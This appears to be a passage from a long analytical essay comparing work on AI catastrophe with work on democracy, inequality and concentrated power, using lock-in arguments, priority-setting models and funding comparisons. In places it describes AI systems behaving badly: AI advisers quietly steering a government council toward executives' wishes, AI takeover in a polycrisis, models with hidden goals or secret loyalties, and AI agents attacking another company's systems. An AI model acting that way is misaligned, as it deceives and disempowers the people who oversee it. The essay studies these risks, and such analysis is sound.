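MacAskill's argument supports work on democracy only if political outcomes can last. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI would make it technically possible for institutions to pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years. By their definition, which MacAskill quotes, a feature of society becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run form was unpredictable before then and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards. The people in power might still be free to change that feature, but they will not do so.

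MacAskill describes how a government that dominated the world might do this. It would write a constitution and train an AGI to understand and enforce it. It would give the AGI control of the police and the army, or build police and military robots that obeyed the constitution. It would store copies of the AGI in several places, so that no accident could destroy them all. As later versions learned and changed, the government would reload the original to check that they still had the same aims. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

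Many of the things that ended earlier regimes might not end future ones. A digital copy of a ruler need not die, as past rulers all did. A government could design AI citizens to share its values, whereas children have often rejected their parents' values. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a regime could save a copy of one perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, so the workforce would never become less loyal. A world government would also have no foreign rivals.

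A regime would not need all this technology at the start. If it were secure for ten years, it could use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and then use those twenty to gain another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It affects how urgent the problem is, because the last good chance to stop such a regime could come well before the technology for permanent rule exists.

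Hutchinson's best reply is that new technology has often destabilized those in power, and advanced AI would produce a great deal of new technology. MacAskill answers that past upheaval does not guarantee future upheaval, and he expects it to end if society eventually discovers nearly everything there is to discover. His argument explains how lock-in could happen, but it is much weaker evidence that it will, and he says he isn't confident that it will.

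Work that brings about a permanent outcome can still have only temporary value. Vasco Grilo, another user of the forum, gave the example of a European Union ban on keeping hens in battery cages. If the ban lasts for ever but would have come a few years later without a particular campaign, the campaign spared hens a few years in cages and made no difference to the number in cages a million years from now. By the same reasoning, people who stop a would-be dictator or prevent extinction this decade may only postpone dictatorship or extinction.

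Ben Millwood used a similar point to challenge the contrast between extinction and politics. As Thorstad argued, preventing extinction now has enormous long-term value only if the risk later becomes very low. People who expect this often hope that humanity will settle other planets, too far apart for one disaster to reach them all. But settlement could preserve ideas and social structures in the same way. Many people who think survival can be permanent therefore have reason to think a political system can be too. Millwood accepted that someone could still reasonably regard extinction as special.

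The exchange gives longtermists good reason to drop the claim that only extinction is permanent, though it doesn't show that political lock-in is equally likely. Hutchinson was inclined to give somewhat more priority to risks other than extinction, but worried that she was partly following the crowd.

### Harms that are already happening

Other critics think people who rank AI catastrophe first have misjudged which problem is urgent. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They believed that most signatories of the extinction statement thought runaway AI was "a way off yet" and would require a scientific advance that nobody could predict. They argued that existing systems were already doing harm, and were sure to worsen inequality and help power-hungry governments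 and unscrupulous companies undermine freedom. People could start reducing those harms immediately.

Part of this argument comes from confusing urgency with nearness. A present harm is urgent if each month of delay adds irreversible damage, as when a faulty system wrongly cuts off people's benefits. But a harm years away may be even more urgent if preparing for it takes years.

A better argument for waiting would be that if nobody can predict what dangerous AI will look like, early work on it may be wasted, so little is lost by waiting until researchers know more. Lazar and colleagues instead called for concrete steps to anticipate risks that had not yet appeared. The argument for waiting would have been reasonable in May 2023, but it is much harder to make after the summer of 2026, when researchers could study hundreds of real AI agents that had attacked another company's systems. Researchers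 now have real cases to work on, and if AI progress is accelerating, they have less time to do that work.

Lazar and colleagues also asked why anyone should trust society to handle future AI if it would not do the hard work of handling the AI it already had. On this view, dealing with present harms tests whether society can manage future AI, and it builds institutions that can respond to new dangers.

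In the illustrative case, starting with B saves 10 units, and working on A later saves another 2. To beat the 14 units from starting with A, the experience gained on B would have to more than double what the team could later achieve on A, from 2 units to more than 4. That is plausible if the work on B involves inspecting AI companies or investigating accidents, since the same inspectors could later look for more dangerous behaviour. It is less plausible if the work involves redistributing income, which teaches officials little about controlling AI.

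They also challenged the signatories to act consistently. If industry leaders believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. This is a fair test of sincerity, but a company's failure to pass it doesn't show that addressing the danger can wait.

### Choosing the task with the deadline

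People may also treat a problem as urgent merely because it has a deadline. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, 2018) reports five experiments in which people tended to choose a less rewarding task because it seemed about to expire.

The Press Herald describes one experiment in which Zhu, a consumer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, and two colleagues let 124 people choose which of two product reviews to write, one paying three chocolates and the other five. Almost everyone chose five. The researchers then told another group that the three-chocolate task had to be finished within ten minutes and the five-chocolate task within 24 hours. Of this group, 31% chose the three chocolates. The deadline gave them no good reason to do so, because they had enough time for either task.

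Later experiments found the same tendency when the reward was money. *People tend to choose impractical and ineffective approaches to tasks and deadlines* (Ercolano, 2018) reports that the effect was stronger among people who felt generally busy. It weakened when the researchers reminded people of the rewards as they were choosing.

The experiments are an argument against false urgency, where waiting does no harm. They could easily be used against either side, since Amodei's warning about the next six to twelve months and a campaign to save democracy before the next election both involve deadlines. But they don't show that people should ignore deadlines when waiting would do harm, and a choice between chocolates is a poor model of how a country chooses between dangers.

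People can also make the opposite mistake of giving deadlines too little weight. In *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance*, Wu (2024) had people play a game in which each task had its own deadline and points. They couldn't finish every task, and more points earned a larger cash bonus. Players tended to choose the tasks worth the most points and neglect the deadlines, which lowered their totals. The more the valuable tasks and the urgent tasks differed, the more players favoured value.

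Wu suggests several reasons for the different result. Zhu's participants made a single choice between similar rewards, such as 12 cents and 16 cents, so they had little reason to think about value. Wu's players chose among tasks worth roughly 50 to 450 points and were told to earn as many points as possible. The players' error is similar to putting extinction first only because it is the largest loss, without asking whether work on it can wait.

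Players who planned the whole order in advance did much better and came close to the best possible score. But Wu had to exclude more people from the planning group than from the other group, which may have made planning look more effective than it was.

### Problems that never get their turn

Even people who estimate every cost of delay correctly can neglect a slow problem for ever, because something else may always be more urgent and each postponement looks harmless. In interviews for *Intensive care physicians' experiences of decision fatigue*, tired doctors described waiting several hours or even a day to take steps such as weaning a patient from a ventilator, because the delay carried no obvious short-term harm. They said fatigue had hardly any effect when a patient was at risk of cardiac arrest. Dealing with democratic decline is easy to postpone in the same way, since a country can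 survive another year of slightly weaker courts. A leader who gains extra powers in an emergency also has a reason to keep finding new emergencies.

The illustrative case shows how the reasoning goes wrong over repeated decisions. Suppose a new emergency as serious as problem A arrives every three years for thirty years, and work on each saves 5 units if it starts at once. Meanwhile, the amount that can be recovered by working on problem B falls by 1 unit every three years. At each decision, waiting on B seems to lose 1 unit and waiting on the emergency seems to lose 3, so the team always chooses the emergency. After ten decisions, it has saved 50 units, and B is beyond repair.

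If the team had begun with B, let the first emergency go and dealt with the other nine, it would have saved 10 + 45 = 55 units. Its mistake was to count the loss from delaying B by three years, when B would in fact be delayed for ever and all 10 units lost.

Emergencies should still sometimes go first. If work on each emergency saved 15 units, the team would be right never to work on B. The danger from AI may also come only once, in which case people could return to other problems after dealing with it. But someone who asks defenders of democracy to wait should be able to say when their work can go ahead, and what will prevent the next emergency from delaying it again.

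Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that repeatedly postponing slow problems could itself end human control. In this account, AI systems direct attention towards vivid crises, and governments move their money and experts to match. Economists who can forecast slow dangers tire of constant interruptions and leave. Governments then rely more on AI, which further weakens their own judgement until they can no longer rebuild it.

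Sahoo's simulation puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years without countermeasures. Common safeguards, such as giving people ways to contest AI decisions, delay it to 25 to 35 years but do not prevent it. These figures come from assumptions in Sahoo's equations rather than observations of any government, so they are not forecasts.

Sahoo proposes a remedy that doesn't depend on the dates. Institutions that work on prevention would have a constitutionally protected budget, which governments could change only by a supermajority and could not divert during a crisis. The drawback is that some money would stay with slow problems even when it was needed for an emergency. The budget could pay for election monitoring, but it could equally pay for AI safety, which was easy to postpone during the years when, as Lambert noted, warnings about AI had little effect.

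## Checking whether one problem causes the other

Comparing what people lose by waiting makes sense only if work on one problem doesn't affect the other. If weak democracy makes an AI catastrophe more likely, putting catastrophe first and democracy second is misleading, because strengthening democracy is one way to reduce the risk of catastrophe. It should then be compared with other ways to reduce that risk, just as a driver who wants to arrive alive would compare better brakes with new tyres or a night's sleep.

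Someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe should still work on democracy if that is the best way to prevent one. If an AI takeover is the most likely way to lose democracy, then someone who cares only about democracy should also work on AI safety. Bengio (2023) makes a case of this kind in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, which treats AI systems that pursue harmful goals as a threat to democracy.

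All of this depends on whether the causal links exist and how strong they are. People have proposed that inequality erodes democracy, that weak democracies can't control AI developers, and that AI makes both catastrophe and democratic decline more likely. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

### From inequality to democratic erosion

Democratic erosion happens when elected leaders weaken the courts, legislatures, press or elections that limit their power. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) examines its causes in 92 countries between 1995 and 2020. It counts a country as eroding if expert ratings fell for both the limits that voters and civil society place on the government and the limits that courts and legislatures place on it. By this standard, 22 countries went through 23 periods of erosion,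 which lasted nine years on average.

Rau and Stokes measured inequality in income after taxes and benefits using the Gini coefficient, which on their scale is 0 if everyone has the same income and 100 if one person has all of it. For a country as equal as Sweden (26.4), their model gave a 4% chance of being in a period of erosion (not of starting one) in a given year. The chance was 8.4% for a country as unequal as the United States (38.4) and 31% for one as unequal as South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data.

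In this model, each extra Gini point multiplies the odds of erosion by about 1.07. If inequality causes erosion, and AI raised the American figure by ten points, the predicted chance of erosion would rise from 8.4% to about 15%.

Several findings support that assumption. The association held when Rau and Stokes allowed for national income, political polarisation, the age of the democracy and the quality of its bureaucracy. It also held when they compared each country with itself at different times, which rules out explanations based on fixed features, such as a country's colonial past. They think erosion is unlikely to cause the inequality. In Bolivia and Ecuador, for example, incomes became more equal under the presidents who eroded democracy.

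They also suggest two ways inequality might damage democracy. It increases polarisation, and voters who despise the other party put up with more abuses by their own. It also makes people cynical about courts and legislatures, so a leader who attacks those institutions can say that little is being lost.

This still isn't proof, because a change within a country, such as factory closures, could increase both inequality and support for strongmen. There were also only 23 periods of erosion to study.

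By contrast, Ansell and Samuels (2018) found that inequality had no effect on the quality of democracy, however they measured either. They argue that economic elites often shape democratic institutions to suit themselves, and so have less reason to undermine them. The quality of a democracy differs from erosion by an elected leader, so both findings could be right. *Capitalism, inequality, and democracy* argues that the historical record doesn't fit the prediction that economically frustrated groups will abandon democracy.

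Schechtl (2025) called the research inconclusive, partly because most studies compare countries and look at income instead of wealth. Rau and Stokes addressed some of this criticism by testing wealth inequality as well. They found that it predicted democratic erosion slightly better than income inequality did, and that the share of wealth held by the richest 1% was the best predictor.

*Oligarchy is a Symptom, Not the Cause* (Frankel, 2026) disputes the common theory that inequality is the root cause of America's political troubles, though Frankel considers its rise highly undesirable. Reducing inequality could still help if it is only one cause among several. There is good evidence that unequal democracies are more likely to erode, and moderate evidence that inequality is part of the reason.

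### From weak democracy to weak control of AI developers

There is much less evidence for the next link. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI, and most of them are in two countries, so researchers can't compare how well 92 countries control these companies.

The argument is that a government needs to know what AI companies are doing and be able to stop them. A free press and an independent legislature help it find out, and independent courts help it enforce its orders. Companies with enough political influence can prevent both. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) includes such influence among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

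Barnett considers company influence reversible, but thinks developing a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo. Even if a company deleted the model, it might be unable to prove that no copies remained. Temporary influence could therefore create a lasting danger if it delayed regulation until the company had trained such a model. The danger could remain even if voters elected a tougher government the following year.

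*Destabilization of the United States*, an essay first written in 2022, argues that a breakdown of American democracy could be the biggest setback for efforts to deal with AI, biological threats, climate change and war between great powers. It cites research that puts the United States in a category of countries with a 4% annual risk of civil conflict. That figure gives some idea of how likely a breakdown is, but the essay has no measurement to support the claim that a breakdown would make AI more dangerous.

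China is the obvious difficulty for this argument. According to *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (Fortunato, 2026), the American government and a handful of AI companies have captured each other, while Beijing has eliminated the tension between public and private power. An autocracy may therefore find it easier than a democracy to make its AI companies obey. However, it can order them to speed up as well as to stop, and fewer people can safely object.

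Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, doubt that democracy always minimises existential risk. They therefore argue, against Rawls, that people choosing principles of justice by his own method would have reason to reject a guarantee of equal political liberty. But even if democracy doesn't always minimise existential risk, it could still be safer than any available alternative.

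On this argument, a government that is able and willing to constrain developers reduces the risk, and democracy is only one possible source of such a government. Some democratic reforms would also contribute more than others. For example, courts that can enforce an order against a trillion-dollar company are much more clearly connected to AI safety than higher turnout in local elections is.

### AI as a cause of both

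AI could also cause democratic decline directly. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* describes several ways AI could help authoritarians, including surveillance, misinformation and the replacement of workers, which would concentrate wealth. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* argues that civil society, political parties and the rule of law help protect democracy, but depend on the underlying distribution of power.

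Some evidence already exists for the milder effects, such as the cases in which officials used administrative data for political punishment, but the larger effects are still predictions.

If AI threatens both democracy and human survival, the two dangers could grow together without either causing the other. Umbrella sales and road accidents both rise when it rains, but banning umbrellas would not make the roads safer. If fast AI progress were driving both dangers, repairing democracy might do little to prevent an AI takeover, while slowing that progress could help with both.

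### The polycrisis model

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explores how several harms from AI might combine to cause a catastrophe. A threat model is an account of how something could go badly wrong. Bales begins with a fairly familiar world in which AI becomes more capable and widespread. Power remains divided among many governments and companies, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI system has unlimited goals like those of Bostrom's paperclip maker.

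The model consists of three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these harms will make one another much worse, and the result will be bad enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. If disinformation alone did 10 units of harm and new weapons alone did 10, the two together would have to do far more than 20 for the second claim to be true.

The harms make one another worse mainly by reducing society's ability to cope. Suppose AI makes disinformation cheap, concentrates wealth and helps small groups develop biological weapons:

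1. As inequality grows, more people want to join the elite than can do so. Some of those left out turn against it and find support among the unemployed. The resulting conflict weakens the state.
2. Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities. They notice less of the damage and have less reason to use their influence to stop it.
3. Disinformation leaves people unable to agree on what has gone wrong or whom to believe, so they struggle to agree on a response.
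4. Hackers steal knowledge about weapons, and more groups become able to attack. Dealing with the attacks uses up money and staff, much as Covid-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity.

Bales describes three ways this could end in catastrophe. In one, power might become extremely concentrated because the institutions that would normally break up a monopoly or resist an autocrat had stopped working. In another, competing groups might hand over more and more decisions to AI, leading to gradual disempowerment.

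The remaining possibility, an AI takeover, would be easier in a society already in this state. An AI system working for a dominant ruler or company might start with much of the power it needed, and divided citizens would be slow to notice and resist. Bales mentions a theory that the Spanish conquered South America more easily than North America because power was more concentrated in South America, so a single strike could capture much of it. On this account, a decline in democracy could help a takeover succeed, and the takeover would then end democracy.

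Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve more study, not that it is inevitable, more likely than not, or the most probable future. He says he hasn't established that people should act to prevent it. He deliberately leaves out good outcomes, such as AI that improves defences against hacking. He also acknowledges that disinformation has plausibly had little effect on election results so far, and that harms can offset each other, as when a dramatic accident leads to regulation that prevents other harms.

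The model therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that disruption in one area can weaken the institutions that manage another, but they warn that evidence of a harmful mechanism doesn't show that it could lead to a permanent catastrophe. If further study did support action, Bales suggests that people might focus on limiting concentrated power and protecting society's ability to think and cooperate. Defenders of democracy already want both, though usually for other reasons.

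### The "pick two" argument

*Inequality &lt;&gt; Democracy &lt;&gt; ASI* (frmsaul, November 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, makes a more ambitious claim about how the problems are connected. It argues that inequality, democracy and artificial superintelligence (ASI) cannot all exist together.

On this view, most voters dislike inequality but accept it for the sake of economic growth. They tolerate low taxes on capital gains and inheritance because they believe these policies make the economy grow and expect to share in the benefits. Subsidised mortgages and workplace pensions invested in shares help convince them, because both give ordinary people a stake in growth.

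Superintelligence would end this bargain because letting a few people keep enormous fortunes would no longer produce extra growth once AI did all the work and decided where to invest. According to frmsaul, voters would notice immediately and vote against inequality. Inequality could then survive only if votes had stopped counting. People who wanted to keep both democracy and inequality would have to do without superintelligence.

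The weakest premise is that voters would notice inequality at once and vote to end it. Rapid change and biased AI advisers might keep them too confused to notice. Or they might notice and not mind, because their own incomes were rising or they thought the owners deserved their fortunes.

Voters might also object to extreme inequality and still not get what they voted for. Frankel writes that the richest 0.01% of Americans have already succeeded in getting the estate tax nearly dismantled. If Ansell and Samuels are right that elites shape democratic institutions to suit themselves, elections and extreme inequality could coexist even after inequality stopped producing growth.

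Still, the owners of superintelligent systems might expect voters to take most of their wealth, even if voters would not. That expectation would give them a strong reason to weaken democracy before the next election. An agreement on how to share the gains from AI, made while ownership is still fairly dispersed, might therefore help protect democracy as well as reduce inequality.

### What the link is worth

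A simple example shows how the strength of the link affects priorities. Suppose a catastrophe is 8% likely if institutions can constrain AI developers and 14% likely if they cannot, and there is a 50% chance that they can. The overall risk is then 11%. The same effort could either raise the chance that institutions can constrain developers to 60% or, if spent on technical safety work, cut the overall risk by 0.5 percentage points.

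| | Institutions matter a lot | Institutions matter a little |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with working institutions | 8% | 8% |
| Risk without them | 14% | 10% |
| Overall risk if working institutions are 50% likely | 11% | 9% |
| Overall risk if they are 60% likely | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| Cut from strengthening institutions | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |
| Cut from direct safety work | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

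Strengthening institutions and direct safety work prevent equally many catastrophes if institutions make a difference of 5 points, because a tenth of 5 is 0.5. If the difference is larger, say 6 points, strengthening institutions prevents more, so even someone who sees no other value in democracy has reason to prefer it. If the difference is only 2 points, direct work prevents more.

These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real difference. The comparison should also count only the part of the difference that institutions cause. If places with working institutions were safer partly because their AI companies happened to be more cautious, building similar institutions elsewhere would achieve less than the table suggests.

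The benefit also shrinks as the chain of causes gets longer. In Rau and Stokes's model, a country with Sweden's level of inequality is 4.4 percentage points less likely to have an eroding democracy than one with America's. Suppose that inequality causes all of this difference, that every eroding democracy loses control of its AI developers, and that losing control adds 6 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Moving from American to Swedish levels of inequality would then cut that risk by about 0.26 percentage points. This huge change in income distribution would reduce the risk about half as much as the direct safety work in the example.

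That change may be well worth making anyway, since poverty and unfairness are bad in themselves. But the argument that redistribution would help prevent AI catastrophe is fairly weak. The argument for strengthening the courts and regulators that deal with AI companies is better, because it doesn't depend on the first step in the causal chain.

The table also rests on the assumption that direct safety work is equally useful whether or not institutions function well. But a test that reveals a dangerous model may achieve little if nobody can stop the company from releasing it. In that case, effective institutions would make safety research more valuable, and putting all resources into either one would be a mistake.

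### Where safety and dispersed power conflict

The two aims sometimes conflict. A single AI developer would have less reason to skimp on safety, and fewer people would be able to use AI to make weapons. But 80,000 Hours warns that the contest to become that developer could raise the stakes so much that powerful people take greater risks to avoid losing.

80,000 Hours illustrates the political danger with an invented scenario. Fearing China, the American government puts all the country's AI development under a council of officials and company executives. The council is meant to give the public more control over AI, but the leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2035, those advisers are quietly steering every major decision towards what the executives want, which gives a few private citizens control over the public.

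Licensing raises a similar problem. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes proposals and laws that require developers to obtain licences, pass evaluations or report incidents. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that only a few firms build the most advanced systems, so the law can oversee them without a massive increase in the state's capacity. But rules can also help keep the number of firms small. If a licence costs, say, $50 million in tests and paperwork, a giant company could easily pay it, but the expense might prevent a start-up from opening.

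Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, worries that a handful of companies are using fear of AI to lock everyone else out of the technology. He is more afraid of this, and of cheap AI-powered hacking, than of a rogue superintelligence. The companies might well profit from such fear, but the danger could still be real, since a company can benefit from a rule that the public needs. A better test of a licensing rule is whether a newcomer with a safe product could afford to comply.

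The strictest safety proposals would give governments a great deal of power. The plan Barnett analyses would have governments ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that could undermine the ban. This plan is easier to carry out while a few large data centres hold most of the chips. Spreading chips among many owners would disperse power, but it could also make the ban impossible to enforce. Governments could police the research limits by tracking AI researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work, but an authoritarian government could easily abuse this monitoring.

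However, waiting to limit training might require even more intrusive controls. Training an advanced model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it afterwards takes only a few. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips. People who fear state surveillance therefore have a reason to support early limits on training, if monitoring a few very large buildings now would avoid monitoring thousands of small ones later.

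Moving power from companies to governments doesn't necessarily disperse it, either. 80,000 Hours notes that stronger oversight could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials. As a compromise, it suggests sharing AI capabilities widely where this is safe and otherwise giving access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and outside auditors. Bengio's proposal also spreads control, by having an international network of laboratories research safe and defensive AI. But giving more organisations access also creates more places from which AI could be stolen.

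### Measures that serve both aims

Other measures reduce both dangers. For example, an auditor can check a model for hidden goals without knowing in advance whether to look for one that training produced by accident or a secret loyalty that an executive added on purpose.

Transparency can also help with both problems. 80,000 Hours suggests requiring AI companies to disclose what their systems can do, how they use them, and which rules they train them to follow. Safety researchers would get earlier warning of dangerous abilities, and legislators could see whether one company was pulling far ahead. Some details would have to stay secret, because they could help competitors catch up or hackers break in. Companies could use this as an excuse to hide things the public ought to know, so it would be better if someone else decided what they could withhold.

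Whistleblower protection makes it harder for people inside a company to conspire. An engineer who learns that a manager has faked a safety test, or has ordered staff to make a model loyal to one person, is more likely to speak up if the law prevents the company from retaliating. This protection may be most useful soon, while AI companies still need many human employees. If AI systems take over most of the work, fewer people will be able to see what is going on.

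None of these measures works without other institutions. An auditor's findings matter little unless a regulator can act on them, and a whistleblower who loses their job needs a court that will hear the case. 80,000 Hours also warns that people in authority could remove safeguards that become inconvenient.

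## Comparing what more money, work and attention would achieve

A donor with a million dollars to give away needs to know how much difference another million would make to each problem. The worst problem may already have thousands of well-paid people working on it, while a smaller one has a few dozen people who cannot afford an office.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Many donors and career advisers compare problems by their scale, tractability and neglectedness. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving first developed the method, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns it into numbers. Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the expected share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. Neglectedness is higher when fewer people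 and dollars already go to the problem.

Each factor is a ratio, and the three multiply together:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

The terms in the middle cancel, leaving the quantity the donor wanted. Suppose that solving a problem would cut the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point, that 100 people work on it, and that another 100 would solve 1% of it. Together, the newcomers would cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points, or 0.0001 points each.

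Problems differ greatly on each factor. For example, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on ending factory farming. 80,000 Hours therefore scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much good, and adds the scores.

Neglectedness matters because people usually take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* gives the example of childhood vaccination. In the 2000s, wider vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money. Large organisations have since taken up those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life. An extra dollar therefore prevents about a tenth as many deaths, even though a child's death is just as bad as it was then.

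80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish logarithmically, meaning each doubling of resources adds the same benefit. If two problems are otherwise alike but one has ten times the money, an extra dollar does about a tenth as much good on the better-funded problem.

### Why the largest problem need not get the next dollar

A simple model shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose the benefit from work on a problem is *w* × ln(*S*), where *S* is spending in millions of dollars and ln is the natural logarithm. The weight *w* combines scale and tractability, because it determines how much good each doubling of spending does. The value of the next million dollars is then roughly *w* ÷ *S*. The figures in the table are invented.

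| Problem | Weight | Spending so far ($ million) | Value of the next $1 million | Value of the next $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 5 | 200 | 0.025 | 0.24 |
| General democracy work | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Work on AI-driven power concentration | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.69 |

Doubling the work on AI safety would do five times as much good as doubling the work on power concentration, but it would cost twenty times as much ($200 million instead of $10 million). The next $1 million would therefore do four times as much good if spent on power concentration.

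That advantage would disappear once spending on power concentration reached $40 million, because 1 ÷ 40 is 0.025. From then on, donors would do best to spend five dollars on AI safety for every dollar they spent on power concentration.

General democracy work ranks far below both. Its weight would have to exceed 250, fifty times that of AI safety, for it to deserve the next dollar first. So a person could care about democracy ten times as much as about AI catastrophe and still give to AI safety. But on the same figures, a donor who thinks AI catastrophe is the most important problem should give first to a political one.

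The table's small budget for power concentration is plausible. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on AI-driven power concentration, and even fewer working on it full-time. It knew of only one public grant programme, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. Many more people in governments, courts, universities and charities work against milder concentrations of power.

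The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, opened the programme in 2024. According to the institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, it funded 13 projects. One is building an index of how far AI helps governments become more authoritarian. Another pays journalists to track AI companies' campaign donations and lobbying.

More money has become available since then. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* invited applications until 2 July 2026. Typical grants would be $100,000 to $2 million a year, and people who wanted to move into the field could apply for money to retrain. Longview still thought too few people worked directly on the problem.

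In the model, twenty new grants of $1 million a year would raise spending on power concentration from $10 million to $30 million. The value of the next million would fall from 0.1 to about 0.033, only slightly above the figure for AI safety. A neglected problem can lose most of its advantage in a single funding round, so a donor who relies on last year's figures may choose badly.

### Weak points of the method

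The weights are mostly guesses. 80,000 Hours calls the trade-offs between its different measures of scale "extremely uncertain" and tells readers that an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough for a first comparison. But in the model, cutting the weight of power concentration from 1 to 0.25 removes its lead over AI safety, so estimates that rough are not precise enough to rank the two. They could still be precise enough to rank AI safety against general democracy work, where the gap is 250-fold, provided the rest of the model is sound.

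Choosing weights also involves moral judgements. 80,000 Hours measures a problem's scale mainly by what matters to future generations, and suggests that people with other values use a different definition. A follower of Rawls might refuse to weigh the right to vote against a small change in extinction risk.

The scores also depend on how broadly each problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems, such as malaria, tend to score better than broad ones, such as global health, and that a motivated person could exploit this. If someone treats power concentration as part of general democracy work, the combined problem has a weight of 2 and spending of $10,010 million, so the next million seems to be worth only 0.0002. Yet the work on power concentration is as neglected as before. General democracy work probably includes other neglected projects too, such as training judges to hear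 cases about AI, so a low score for "democracy" is a poor reason to reject a particular project.

It is also unclear whose work to count as opposing AI-driven concentration of power. Competition regulators, judges and reporters already resist concentrated power, though not with superintelligence in mind. If their work does as much against the AI-driven form as $1 billion of dedicated spending would, the next $1 million is worth about 0.001 instead of 0.1, far less than the same amount spent on AI safety. 80,000 Hours usually counts only dedicated work and accounts for the rest by lowering the tractability score. That is consistent, but it still requires a guess about how much the other work achieves.

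The logarithmic curve may be wrong as well. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns can increase when fewer than about 100 people work on an issue, and AI-driven power concentration had fewer than that in 2025. A few dozen people may achieve little until enough others join to draft laws, test models and brief legislators. Some political work also produces results only at the end, since a bill that falls one vote short doesn't become law.

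The curve is least reliable for large changes. Taken literally, the model implies that donors should divide all $10,210 million in proportion to the weights, which would cut general democracy work by 85%, to about $1,460 million. But some of that money might pay for counting votes, and losing it could do far more damage than the curve predicts, so an argument about where to give additional money doesn't justify cutting existing funding.

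For someone choosing a career, differences in skill can matter more than anything in the table. According to 80,000 Hours, the best people in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. On the model's figures, the work of a voting-rights lawyer who is 100 times as effective as the median person in election law is worth 0.01 per unit of effort, against 0.025 for a median AI safety researcher. She would do more good by moving to AI safety if she would be at least a median researcher, but more by staying if she would be only a tenth as good as the median.

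Extra effort can also do harm, which the model does not include. 80,000 Hours thinks most people should keep AI-driven power concentration in mind instead of working on it directly, because clumsy work could give ambitious people ideas for seizing power, or convince rivals that they must seize it first.

### The distraction argument

The comparison so far has assumed that effort on one problem doesn't affect the others. Critics who make the distraction argument say this is false for AI catastrophe, because talk of it draws attention and resources away from harms that are already happening. If they are right, work on AI catastrophe is worth less than it appears, because its gains come with losses on other problems.

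The news site The Intercept published a recent version of this argument, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), the week after Coxon's resignation, when the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development. Lennard wrote that, whether or not the executives were sincere, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She also argued that the same people would probably profit from both the AI boom and investment in AI safety.

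The warnings also followed the attack on Hugging Face and a widely read resignation, which gives another explanation for their timing. Lennard acknowledges that AI shares had fallen during the latest round of warnings, which makes it less likely that they were a sales pitch. Her example of the data centres also counts partly against her. If three years of talk about extinction had distracted the public from present harms, opposition to those harms would probably not have been growing.

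AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates the social effects of automated systems, makes a more developed version of this argument, about how people set priorities. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously but object to longtermist calculations in which even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any present violation of human rights. The 1% is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, so the calculation is less rigorous than it looks.

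Müller and Spielkamp also think the arithmetic is biased towards dangers with short, simple causes, though they accept that this bias needs more research. In a longer chain of causes, human rights abuses might erode democracy, which might leave countries unable to cooperate against an existential threat. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, but say longtermists give it far less attention.

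They point out that funding has followed the calculations. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, had directed $336 million to AI safety research, 84 times the $4 million for the programme on power concentration.

Their criticism is strongest against people who give extinction lexical priority, or a weight so large that it has the same effect. It is weaker against someone who compares problems at the margin, because that person may well fund work on rights or elections while believing that extinction would be worse. The $336 million figure shows what one donor chose to fund, but not what the donor would have funded otherwise. People harmed by today's AI systems lost a great deal if the money would have gone to investigating those systems, but nothing if it would have gone to malaria nets.

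### The steps in the argument

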